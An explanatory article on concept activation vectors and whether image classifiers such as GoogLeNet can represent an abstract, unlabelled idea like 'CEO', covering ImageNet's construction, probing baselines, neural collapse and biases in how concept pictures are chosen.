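# Concept vectors for abstract ideas a network was never trained to classify, such as "CEO"

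## The CEO example and the ideas needed to follow it

A concept activation vector (CAV), or concept vector, is a direction in a neural network's internal numbers that represents an idea a person chooses, such as "striped" or "female". Kim, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain introduced the method for image classifiers in *TCAV* (2017). To make a concept vector, an analyst needs a trained network and some example pictures of the idea; Kim and colleagues used between 30 and 500. The analyst does not have to retrain the network, and the idea does not have to be one of the categories into which the network sorts pictures.

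Most of the concepts in the paper, such as colours, textures, dogs and arms, are things one can point at in a photograph, but CEO is more abstract. In the December 2017 version, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote that vectors for "more abstract concepts can be constructed (e.g., CEO)", and reminded readers that many of the concepts they had learned were not classes of the network. They kept the example in the 2018 conference version, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they used a CEO vector to sort pictures of stripes and found pinstripes at the top.

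The example is odd because a chief executive is someone a board has appointed to run a company, and no photograph shows the appointment. Photographs of chief executives often show suits, offices and men. In 2017 the group listed "CEOs wear suits" among the relations that their tests confirmed. Taken literally, the sentence about CEO is a weak claim, since an analyst can construct a vector from almost any two sets of pictures. Readers naturally take it as the more interesting claim that the resulting vector represents the idea of a CEO.

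Kim and colleagues wanted such vectors so that explanations could draw on more than a network's input pixels and output category names. They argued that the network's internal representations are far richer than either. In one of their examples, someone auditing a classifier for fairness wants to know whether gender affects its output, even though no pixel or category is labeled "man" or "woman". Kim and colleagues also credited earlier work by Nicholas Carlini, who had trained simple classifiers on the numbers in a network's last layer to recognize ideas outside its label list.

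### From a photograph to a class score

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns names from a fixed list. Its makers choose these names, called training labels, in advance. They then run many labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjust its internal weights so that it ranks the right label first more often. In the ImageNet challenge, the best-known public contest for such programs, an entry could give up to five names per picture, in descending order of confidence.

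The network's layers sit between the picture and the names. A digital picture is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for one picture are that layer's activations. Kim and colleagues write layer $l$ as a function $f_l$ that turns a picture $x$ into a list of $m$ activations, $f_l(x)$. In the networks discussed here, a layer's output has a width, a height and a number of channels (different measurements made at the same position), and $m$ is the product of the three. A layer of 14 by 14 positions with 528 channels gives 103,488 activations for a single photograph.

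At the end of the chain the network produces one number for each training label. This number is the class score, or logit. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $k$ is one label and $j$ runs over all the labels, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other label. For a photograph of an executive behind a desk, the scores for "suit" and "desk" might both be high, but a network without a CEO label has no score for "CEO".

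A linear classifier is much simpler. It multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With two numbers per picture, this amounts to drawing a straight line on graph paper and checking which side each picture's dot falls on.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first large for pictures with parallel lines and the second large for pictures with a lot of green. Three striped pictures, of a deckchair, a flag and a tiger, form the concept set and land at (8, 2), (9, 3) and (7, 4). Three photographs picked at random form the negative set and land at (2, 3), (1, 4) and (3, 2). The vertical line where the first activation equals 5 separates the two sets. The concept vector for "striped" is the arrow perpendicular to this line, pointing from the random pictures towards the striped ones. The word "striped" appears nowhere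 in the network and comes from the analyst, who gave that name to the folder of striped pictures.

The folder could instead hold photographs of chief executives. If these land apart from the random pictures, an arrow will again point towards them, but it will not record why they landed there. If every executive wore pinstripes and nothing else set the photographs apart, the arrow for "CEO" would be the same as the arrow for "striped". A real layer has many thousands of activations rather than two, so CEO pictures can differ from random ones in many ways at once.

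### Two datasets with one name

The network in the 2017 experiments was GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google whose trained weights are public. CEO was not one of its labels, even though its training pictures and the CEO pictures both came from "ImageNet", because that name refers to two datasets of very different size.

The full ImageNet is an attempt to illustrate the nouns of English. It takes its vocabulary from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, and its makers aim for an average of 1,000 pictures per set, according to ImageNet's *News and updates*. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that it has 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts. The challenge used 1,000 of these concepts and 1,431,167 images, about a tenth of the full set's images. Yang and colleagues note that researchers who write "ImageNet" without qualification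 usually mean this smaller set. Its training portion has 1,281,167 images, and the other 150,000 are for validation and testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*.

The two sets differ most in their coverage of people. Yang and colleagues count 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet, containing roughly 8.3% of its pictures, and three in the challenge set: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

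GoogLeNet was trained on ImageNet's challenge set, while Kim and colleagues took their CEO pictures from the Fall 2011 release of the full set. They acknowledge in a footnote that the network was trained on only a subset of ImageNet's labels. They therefore had CEO photographs that ImageNet's annotators had already checked, even though the category played no part in the network's training.

### What "never trained to classify" can mean

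The phrase has at least three readings, which differ a good deal in strength. It can mean that the name is missing from the training labels, that the thing itself is missing from the training pictures, or that nothing inside the network corresponds to the idea. Kim's slides for a 2018 conference talk, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, say the method's goal is to measure the importance of a concept "even if the concept was not part of the training", but also that it does so "if and only if your network learned about it". Both statements can hold only if "part of the training" refers to labels, and a later slide mentions training data that nobody had tagged with the concept. Stripes, for example, have no label of their own, but they occur in nearly every photograph labeled "zebra".

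The only thing certain about CEO is that it is not a class label, since ImageNet's official class list, *browse synsets*, has no entry for it. The list does include much of what surrounds a chief executive in a photograph, such as suit, Windsor tie, desk, filing cabinet, limousine and fountain pen. The network was trained to tell suits from 999 other things, so its layers very probably contain activations that respond to suits. A CEO vector could draw on those activations without using any idea of a chief executive.

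The same list allows a check on what Kim and colleagues wrote about their other examples, and the result is mixed.

| Idea | On the list of 1,000 labels? |
| --- | --- |
| CEO | No |
| Striped | No |
| Doctor | No; "lab coat" and "stethoscope" come nearest |
| Suit | Yes |
| Lab coat | Yes |
| Siberian husky | Yes |
| Corgi | Yes, as two breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan |
| Necktie | Not in general, but Windsor tie, bow tie and bolo tie are |

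In 2017 the group correctly wrote that "many" of their concepts were not classes. In 2018 they stated that none of the concepts they tested was among the training labels. If the public version of GoogLeNet follows the challenge list, the 2018 claim is wrong for Siberian husky and doubtful at best for ties. The 2017 paper makes the opposite mistake in its fairness illustration, which relies on an output class for "doctor" that is not on the list.

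These errors don't affect the CEO example itself, but they weaken the support it gets from neighbouring examples. A good vector for Siberian husky is weak evidence about ideas outside the label list, because the network was trained to separate huskies from everything else, including other sled dogs. CEO should be compared with ideas that are not on the list, and most of those, like stripes, are directly visible in a picture.

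Some chief executives probably appear in the training pictures, though this is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's annotators received one target concept at a time, with instructions to click on every picture that contained it, whatever else the picture showed. A portrait of an executive could therefore enter the challenge set under "suit" or "Windsor tie" without anyone recording who was wearing it. People also appear incidentally in photographs of pets, household objects and sports. Enough people appear in the challenge pictures that Dulhanty and Wong, whose work Yang and colleagues cite, analyzed them with software that estimates age and gender. Males aged 15 to 29 were the largest subgroup, though such software has biases. No label marks the chief executives, so they can't be counted that way, and inspecting the pictures would hardly help because an executive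 and an estate agent can look much the same.

The remaining reading concerns whether some activation inside the network, or some combination of activations, responds to the idea. The lack of a CEO label does not settle this. Training could plausibly produce a stripe detector, because it helps to identify zebras. A CEO detector has a less obvious use, since none of the 1,000 labels depends on telling a CEO from anyone else in a suit. That makes a CEO detector less plausible but does not rule it out, because a network may well contain features that arose as by-products of something else. Finding a CEO vector does not settle the question either, because the fitting procedure returns a vector whether or not the network "learned about" the idea. The analyst therefore has to check Kim's "if and only if" condition by other means.

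CEO is therefore an off-label concept in the narrow sense, and three questions about it remain open. The first is whether the network represents the idea at all, or only the clothes, rooms and faces that tend to go with it. The second is whether the vector captures the idea, given that the analyst defined it using only a folder of photographs. The third is whether the network uses whatever the vector captures. GoogLeNet has no CEO score, so "use" here has to mean an effect on the score of a label it does have, such as "suit".

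## What a trained network represents beyond its labels

Training adjusts GoogLeNet's weights only to raise the score of the right label, and the right label for a photograph of a suit does not depend on who is wearing it. The activations can still carry information about the wearer. A layer with 103,488 activations can hold far more information than is needed to identify one of 1,000 labels, and much of a photograph's content survives many layers of processing. The information a CEO vector can pick up depends on how much of that content remains at the layer the analyst examines.

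Researchers usually study this by decoding. They leave the network's weights fixed, record one layer's activations for many pictures, and fit a linear classifier that predicts some property from those activations, such as the colour of an object. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on new pictures, the property is decodable at that layer. A decodable property may not affect the network's predictions, and an accuracy measured on a few dozen pictures is a rough estimate.

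### Detectors for things without a label

A network keeps information beyond its labels partly because labels share features. A feature that responds to collars helps to recognise "suit", "lab coat" and "Windsor tie", so training tends to strengthen it, and an analyst can later use it for an idea that none of those labels names. Training also strengthens features for things that have no label of their own but are good clues to one. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained to sort photographs by place. Its labels named only places, yet many units (channels) in a late layer responded to particular objects. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in the photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of kinds of place for which it was the best clue.

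If GoogLeNet follows that pattern, it should have detectors for the parts of a CEO photograph that help predict some label, but none for the job title. Similar networks do have detectors for some of these parts. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) reports that an ImageNet-trained network has units in its late layers that respond to people's heads, although "head" is not an ImageNet label.

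Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the search for such detectors into a measurement. They assembled pictures with outlines for 584 kinds of object and 234 parts of objects, along with labels for scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the outline of each concept:

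$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the marks and the outline}}{\text{area inside either of them}}$$

They counted a unit as a detector for the concept if this ratio, taken over the whole collection, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since almost 96% of the combined area can lie outside the overlap, but they report that networks ranked the same at other thresholds.

In AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, units in the first two layers mostly matched colours and textures, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. These object and part detectors began to emerge only after about 10,000 training steps. The same architecture developed more of them when trained to recognise places than when trained to recognise ImageNet's objects. A version trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because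 its input contained no colour.

Counting the units that each detect a concept can miss concepts the network represents, because a concept vector does not have to line up with any single unit. Bau and colleagues showed this by mixing the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with a random rotation. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, even though a rotation preserves every distance between pictures and a linear classifier can do exactly as well after it. GoogLeNet could therefore lack a CEO unit and still have a direction, spread over hundreds of units, that separates chief executives from other people.

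In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on 365 place labels, including "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". It had no label for aeroplanes, but one of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to them. On ImageNet photographs, which were not used to train the network, a threshold on that unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the whole layer, they matched units to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

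They also switched off the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, so these detectors helped it classify scenes. However, all of them respond to things with a visible shape or surface, so they are better evidence that a network could represent "necktie" than that it could represent "CEO".

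### What an untrained network already gives away

Kim and colleagues started with chosen concepts rather than asking what each unit responds to. For each concept, they measured the held-out accuracy of a linear classifier at every layer of GoogLeNet, using test sets a third the size of the fitting sets. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people started lower and rose in the higher layers. Kim and colleagues call objects and people "more abstract", but they mean more abstract than colours, which is a much weaker sense than the one in which CEO is abstract.

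The colour result is weak evidence about what GoogLeNet represents, because a linear classifier could tell the colour pictures apart using only their raw pixels. Kim and colleagues generated these pictures by filling colour channels with random values around 0.5 and leaving the other channels empty. Each classifier also only had to separate its concept from others in the same group, such as stripes from zigzags and dots, which is easier than separating it from all other kinds of image.

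To find out what training contributed, one needs to compare the trained network with its untrained version, whose weights are random. Random weights scramble a picture without erasing it, and a linear classifier can often undo enough of the scrambling to detect a concept.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much can be decoded from a network before any training. They used artificial pictures to control every property. In one set, each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a linear classifier could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. In another set, each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and a linear classifier could decode the colour perfectly from the same layer.

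They then trained networks to recognise one property and ignore the others. The target property became easier to decode than before training, unless decoding accuracy was already at its maximum. The others became harder to decode but stayed above chance. Training therefore discards only some of the irrelevant information, which is another reason why ideas outside the training labels can remain readable.

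Training can weaken a network's representation of a property even when that property is useful. When either shape or colour was enough to predict the label every time, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was less decodable in two of its layers than in the untrained network. Something similar could happen to features of a CEO photograph that have an easier substitute. If the lapels are enough to identify "suit", the network may represent finer details of the cut less well.

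Hermann and Lampinen also ran a test on short strings of ones and zeros instead of pictures. An easy property was one that a linear classifier could read from the string, and a hard one required combining digits in a nonlinear way. The easy property remained decodable even when it was useless for the task, but the hard one was reliably decodable only when the network was relying on it. The network was small and the data artificial, so the result may not carry over to photographs. If it does, CEO is less likely to be decodable from GoogLeNet, because it is a very hard property to read from a picture and GoogLeNet's labels do not require it.

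Any claim that a network "learned" an off-label idea therefore needs an untrained network as its baseline. Suppose a classifier tells CEO photographs from random ones with 92% held-out accuracy in GoogLeNet, and with 84% in a copy with random weights, using the same layer and pictures. The 84% doesn't depend on training the network and could come from plain backgrounds and an upright shape in the middle of the frame. Only the extra eight percentage points could reflect something that training added, and even that could be a representation of suits rather than of the idea of a CEO.

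By this standard, the rise in accuracy with depth that Kim and colleagues found for objects and people is more informative than the flat line for colours. They compared layers with each other, not with an untrained copy. But accuracy fell towards the output in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, so a rise is hard to explain without training.

### Neural collapse and the last layers

Accuracy does not keep rising for every concept. Close to the output, a network that predicts its labels very well may preserve little other information. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described an extreme case in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training classifiers that already labeled every training picture correctly, and tracked the activations of the last layer before the class scores.

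Write $h_i$ for those activations on training picture $i$, $\mu_c$ for their average over all pictures with label $c$, and $\bar\mu$ for the average of these class means over all $K$ labels. Neural collapse means that, as training continues:

$$h_i \to \mu_{c(i)}, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\bar\mu,\ \mu_{c'}-\bar\mu) \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (c \neq c')$$

According to the left-hand part, all pictures with the same label end up at the same point. According to the right-hand part, the class means spread out evenly, with the same angle between any two of them. For 1,000 labels, the cosine of that angle is about −0.001, so it is almost a right angle. The class means also become equally distant from the centre. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the weights that produce the class scores line up with the class means too. The network then in effect picks the label whose mean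 is nearest.

After complete collapse, two training pictures labeled "suit" have identical activations, even if one shows a chief executive in a boardroom and the other shows a jacket on a hanger. No classifier could tell them apart at that layer. Similarities between labels also disappear, so "suit" is no closer to "Windsor tie" than to "goldfish".

Real networks only approach this state. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. Collapse is also defined on training pictures, and an analyst's CEO photographs will mostly be new to the network. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse can fail on test pictures, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse performance on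 new tasks.

An experiment on training losses, the error formulas that training minimises, clearly shows that networks can lose off-label information. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine losses. With each, they trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the last layer before the class scores, for eight other image datasets. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the losses.

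| Training loss | ImageNet | Pets | Food | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax (the usual choice) | 77.0 | 92.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 92.9 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Switching from the usual loss to cosine softmax raises accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 23.6 points on cars. Accuracy on pets hardly changes, presumably because ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog but don't require the network to tell one model of car from another. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses with higher ImageNet accuracy packed the pictures of each class more tightly together. The networks differed consistently only in the last third of their layers, and when they were fully retrained on the new tasks, the gaps in accuracy almost vanished.

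In 2017 Kim and colleagues suggested that an analyst who cares only about the final prediction could use the last layer by default. This is risky for an idea that isn't one of the network's labels, because the last layer best preserves the differences between labels. A CEO vector from that layer is likely to consist of whatever distinguishes "suit" from "desk".

### Where current vision models keep it

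Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks that few people would choose today. Many current models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, which exchanges information between patches, followed by a feedforward step, which expands each patch's list, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. Analysts usually read the output of a whole block, most often the last one.

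Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, tested that habit on a transformer with 86 million weights and 11 sets of pictures. When they first retrained the network on each set, the last layers were the best to read from. Without retraining, the last layers got worse the more the pictures differed from the training data, and the middle layers declined less. Whether an idea falls outside the training labels depends on the network, and CEO may well have been a label for this one, which was trained on ImageNet-21k, the large version of ImageNet that Kim and colleagues took their CEO pictures from.

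In November 2026, a much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), fitted nearly 90,000 linear classifiers to 15 vision models, with between 22 million and 7 billion weights, on 18 sets of pictures. Some of the models had learned from labels, and others, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, had learned without them. For 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and picture set, the classifiers worked best on the expanded list inside the feedforward step, after the nonlinear function. The usual location, the output of a block, was best in only 5.9%.

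The gain from choosing the best location depends on the pictures. For a DINOv3 model with 307 million weights, there was no gain on flowers, where the last block's output already gave 99.7% accuracy. On Quickdraw, a collection of drawings, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.0%. Across the 18 sets, the gain tended to be larger where the models did worse to begin with (a correlation of 0.87). These gains are upper limits, since the researchers picked the best location after seeing the test results.

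The two studies disagree about depth. In the March study, the feedforward step was the best place to read the network in the middle layers, but it did badly in the final layers when the pictures were unfamiliar. In the November study, the feedforward step in the final layer was most often the best place, although the best depth varied and moved earlier as the researchers corrupted the pictures more heavily. The studies may differ partly because the March one used a special summary token and the November one used an average over the patches. For a CEO vector, it makes sense to try several depths in the second half of the network, including the feedforward step, rather than rely on the last output alone. This advice is by analogy, because none of the 18 datasets involves classifying anything like a job title.

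### From fire to "angry"

Abstract ideas have had much less attention. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews the little earlier work on them. In 2025, Sven Naber, Diego Frassinelli and Sabine Schulte im Walde tested whether vision transformers place pictures of related abstract nouns near each other, and found weak but non-random neighbourhoods. When they combined several pictures for each noun, its nearest neighbours agreed with those from text more often than chance would predict. Ding and colleagues add that the neighbourhoods are unstable, and cite work by Tarun Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde in which simple image statistics largely explained why abstract and concrete nouns looked separable. These activations therefore hold some information about abstract ideas, but it is weak, and some of it may only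 reflect brightness or colour.

In October 2026 Ding and colleagues traced how two models arrive at an abstract idea. They studied a version of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. They hypothesized that the models reach an abstract idea through a concrete stand-in, as people do when they read a drawing of a flaming face as "angry".

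The 1,355 concepts came from a psycholinguistic database of human word ratings, and are words that people rated as fairly abstract but still easy to picture. "Chemistry" qualifies because people picture test tubes, while "dog" is too concrete and "truth" is too hard to picture. The dataset has 269,610 icons, about 200 for each concept. A language model listed the things visible in each icon and marked each one as a perceptual quality (such as a colour), an object, an abstract idea or a piece of writing. Human raters found the icons reasonably good matches for their concepts, scoring them 3.86 on average on a five-point scale, against 1.85 for random pairings.

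To see inside the models, Ding and colleagues trained transcoders. A transcoder is a replacement for the feedforward step of one block that computes nearly the same output from a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given picture:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the step, and TopK keeps the 1,024 largest of 49,152 features and sets the rest to zero. The list is longer so that each feature is more likely to stand for a single thing. CLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the icons, and replacing all 12 feedforward steps with transcoders lowered this only slightly, to 72.9%.

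Ding and colleagues named each feature by checking which visible things its activation went along with across the icons. They then worked backwards from the score for the abstract concept. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is its own activation times the rate at which $t$ responds to it:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

They followed the positive contributions back through the network and split the credit for the final score among the features along the way.

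Colours, simple shapes and other perceptual qualities received the most credit at every layer. The share for objects, abstract ideas and writing grew gradually with depth. On many paths, objects came before the abstract idea, as the hypothesis predicts. But features did not always get closer in meaning to the target along a path. On some paths the resemblance peaked early, and on others it dipped in the middle. For icons that spelled out their concept, the path instead ran from perceptual features to features for writing. This path was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

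Three annotators judged whether the concrete features stood for the abstract idea or were only related to it. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% when Ding and colleagues swapped in the wrong target. In 45.6% of the links, the concrete feature stood in for an abstract idea from the same situation, which is the relation the hypothesis describes.

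Ding and colleagues also added random noise to the features on the paths with most credit, and the probability of the right concept dropped sharply. At one noise level, disturbing the features that carried half of the credit cut that probability about sevenfold. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features from outside the paths had almost no effect. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because about 95% of the features are inactive for any one picture and a random draw may consist mostly of inactive ones. In a more convincing experiment, they kept only the traced features, added back the most active 4% of the others, and recovered 98% of the original score. When they replaced the traced features with a random set of the same size, the same additions recovered less than a quarter of the score.

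The stand-ins are the least surprising part of this, because the selection of words favoured ideas with a conventional picture, and an icon for "angry" contains only concrete marks for a model to use. The order in which the features appear and the score's dependence on them are more informative. However, the noise affected whole paths, including colours and shapes, so it does not isolate the effect of fire on "angry".

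Ding and colleagues also checked whether the stand-ins were just words that appear alongside the abstract word in captions like those CLIP was trained on. The correlation was only about 0.07, and little of it remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the links come from the model's internal organisation more than from captions. That conclusion may be premature, because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Flames and anger could appear together in the training images without the captions mentioning fire.

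### Two readings of "the network represents CEO"

Saying that a network represents CEO could mean that it has a separate feature for the idea, which responds to a chief executive in a hoodie or on a factory floor as well as to one behind a desk. It could also mean only that a weighted sum of features for suit, tie, face and desk is high for most CEO photographs. A linear classifier would find a vector in either case, and could score equally well on new photographs from the same source.

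Suppose the sum gives two points for a suit and one each for a tie, a face and a desk. A typical portrait of a chief executive scores five points, and so does a picture of a bank clerk in a suit and tie at a desk. A founder in a T-shirt at a desk scores two. If the network had a separate feature for CEO, the founder should score higher than the clerk.

In terms of vectors, one can split the CEO vector into the part that the other four account for and a remainder:

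$$v_{\text{CEO}} = a_1 v_{\text{suit}} + a_2 v_{\text{tie}} + a_3 v_{\text{face}} + a_4 v_{\text{desk}} + r$$

If the weighted-sum reading is right, $r$ is an accident of the particular photographs; otherwise, it should still separate chief executives from other people in new ones. The size of $r$ alone doesn't show which reading is right, because with 100,000 activations and a few dozen pictures there will always be a large remainder, and some of it will be about things the analyst forgot to list, such as grey hair or a glass wall. The analyst can instead test whether $r$ predicts who is a chief executive in pictures where clothes, faces and rooms are the same for both groups, and whether it does so better than in an untrained copy of the network.

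Both readings can be true of one network at different depths. A CEO feature would have to be computed from earlier features, most obviously those for clothes and rooms. A nonlinear step would make it a distinct feature, one that responds to the right combinations of those earlier features and not to each separately. An analyst could use transcoders to check whether a single feature is active across very different photographs of CEOs, or whether the attribution is always split among features for suits, ties and desks.

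In GoogLeNet, a weighted sum is much more likely than a dedicated CEO feature. A CEO feature would not help the network predict its labels, and the detectors it learns without labels are mostly for visible things that do help with some label. The answer is less clear for CLIP, because people write the word "CEO" in captions. But CLIP also responds to writing in images, so a conference slide with the letters "CEO" on it might score high whoever is standing in front of it. Before interpreting a CEO vector from CLIP, an analyst should remove photographs with legible name plates, logos or captions from the concept set.

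## Turning an abstract idea into a set of pictures

A photograph can show stripes directly, but it can represent the job of CEO only through other things, such as clothes and furniture. Whoever picks the photographs also picks those things, often without meaning to. Kim and colleagues made their CEO vector from photographs that ImageNet's makers had already picked.

### How a CEO picture gets into ImageNet

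Each ImageNet category starts as a WordNet entry, and the entry for CEO may cover more than one job. ConceptNet is a public database of word meanings that draws partly on WordNet, and its page *chief executive officer* lists "chief operating officer" as a synonym, although many companies have both. If the WordNet entry has the same synonym, ImageNet's CEO category could include people who were never CEOs.

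ImageNet's makers searched for each entry on several image search engines. They also added related words to the queries and translated them into other languages to get more varied pictures, according to Yang and colleagues. Such search engines were right only about 10% of the time, so ImageNet's makers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the pictures. Each worker saw the category's name, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures. A picture entered ImageNet once enough workers agreed that it contained the target, and categories that are hard to recognise by sight needed more agreement.

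A worker can check a picture of a Burmese cat against the definition, but can only judge whether someone looks like a chief executive, unless the worker recognises the person or the picture includes a readable caption. Agreement between workers then mainly shows that they share an idea of how a CEO looks, and requiring more agreement would favour the most typical-looking executives. Yang and colleagues add that workers tend to answer "yes" to such questions, especially when a picture fits a stereotype.

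### Why search engines return the most distinctive pictures

The workers only saw the images that search engines had found, and those were already skewed. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph whether someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume. ImageNet's beekeepers are mostly surrounded by bees, and its mothers are mostly holding children, even though a woman is still a mother when she is alone. Stock photography makes this worse, presumably because an agency selling a picture of a "CEO" wants buyers to recognise the job at a glance.

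This kind of selection can distort a concept set even if every picture in it is correct. Suppose the web has 1,000 photographs of real chief executives, 400 of which show a suit. If the search engines and the workers together keep half of the pictures with suits and one in twenty of the others, the concept set will contain 200 pictures with suits and 30 without. Suits then appear in 87% of the set, compared with 40% of the original photographs.

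Famous people can also skew a set of pictures. Yang and colleagues found that most of ImageNet's pictures of "first lady" show Michelle Obama, who held that position while the dataset was being built. A few much-photographed executives could similarly dominate the pictures of CEOs, and the vector would then partly represent their faces.

### Which kinds of people can a picture show?

Yang and colleagues tried to work out which of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people are visual. First, twelve graduate students marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, either because the name was offensive or because applying it to someone's photograph could cause offence, as with religion or sexual orientation. The researchers called the remaining 1,239 "safe", meaning only that the name itself is inoffensive, and they stress that a safe label can't necessarily be inferred from a picture.

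Crowd workers then rated the imageability of each safe category, or how easily they could form a mental picture of it, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "ballet dancer" as an example of a very easy category and "liar" as a very hard one. Each category received 8.8 ratings on average, and Yang and colleagues excluded workers who did badly on 20 obvious cases.

The median rating was 2.60. Yang and colleagues advise against training a classifier on categories rated below 4, and only 158 categories reached that level. Rock star (4.86) and cashier (4.20) passed, while bookworm (3.77), job candidate (2.64) and hobbyist (1.20) did not. The 1,081 categories that failed contain 443,547 pictures, more than three times as many as the categories that passed, so having many verified photographs does not show that a category is visible.

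The paper does not include a rating for CEO or boss, as the full list of scores is in a separate file. The most useful comparison is "professor", an example in the instructions of a word between the extremes, because professors may share some features but can also look very different from one another. The same is true of chief executives, so a middling score seems likely.

Even a high score would not show that pictures can identify a CEO. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters thought of their own relatives. Familiarity also affects the scores. "Peasant" scored 3.36, but "cotter", a kind of Scottish peasant, scored only 1.70. A rater who has seen many stock photographs of executives might find a CEO very easy to imagine, and the rating would then measure how well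 known the stereotype is.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a network recognises imageable categories more accurately. They took 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 pictures each and trained a classifier from scratch on 700 pictures per category. On new pictures it was right 55.9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Accuracy was 63.8% for the imageable categories and 53.0% for the others. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

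| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike and differ from other categories |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | The network confused it with a second category of bridegrooms |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | The pictures show all kinds of groups talking |
| Ancient (a person of ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% | Many pictures show artifacts |

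"Ancient" is the most worrying case for a CEO vector. The search engines returned ancient objects, and some workers accepted them without reading that the category was for people. The network then learned to recognise the colours and shapes of old artifacts, and scored 89% on the category even though ancient people were never photographed. It could pick out new pictures from the same source, but its accuracy is almost no evidence that it could recognise ancient people. A linear classifier could likewise separate CEO pictures with 89% held-out accuracy by recognising boardroom tables.

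### What pictures of chief executives show

Researchers have measured gender in pictures of occupations much more often than they have measured clothes or rooms. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Three crowd workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. In the results for CEO, women were 11% of the people shown, compared with 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO? Google image results can shift gender biases* (2015). The searches date from July 2013, less than two years after the ImageNet release that Kim and colleagues used.

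CEO was an unusually bad case. For nearly half of the occupations, the two percentages were within five points. Kay and colleagues estimated that women would make up about 45% of the results for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. They also found signs that the results exaggerated the majority gender, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.06).

Choosing the pictures by hand may not remove the bias. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues asked people to choose one of eight pictures of an occupation for a business presentation. Participants tended to choose someone of the gender more common in the job, even after the researchers controlled for how competent, professional or attractive the person looked. An analyst who picks "good" examples of a CEO from search results is doing much the same task.

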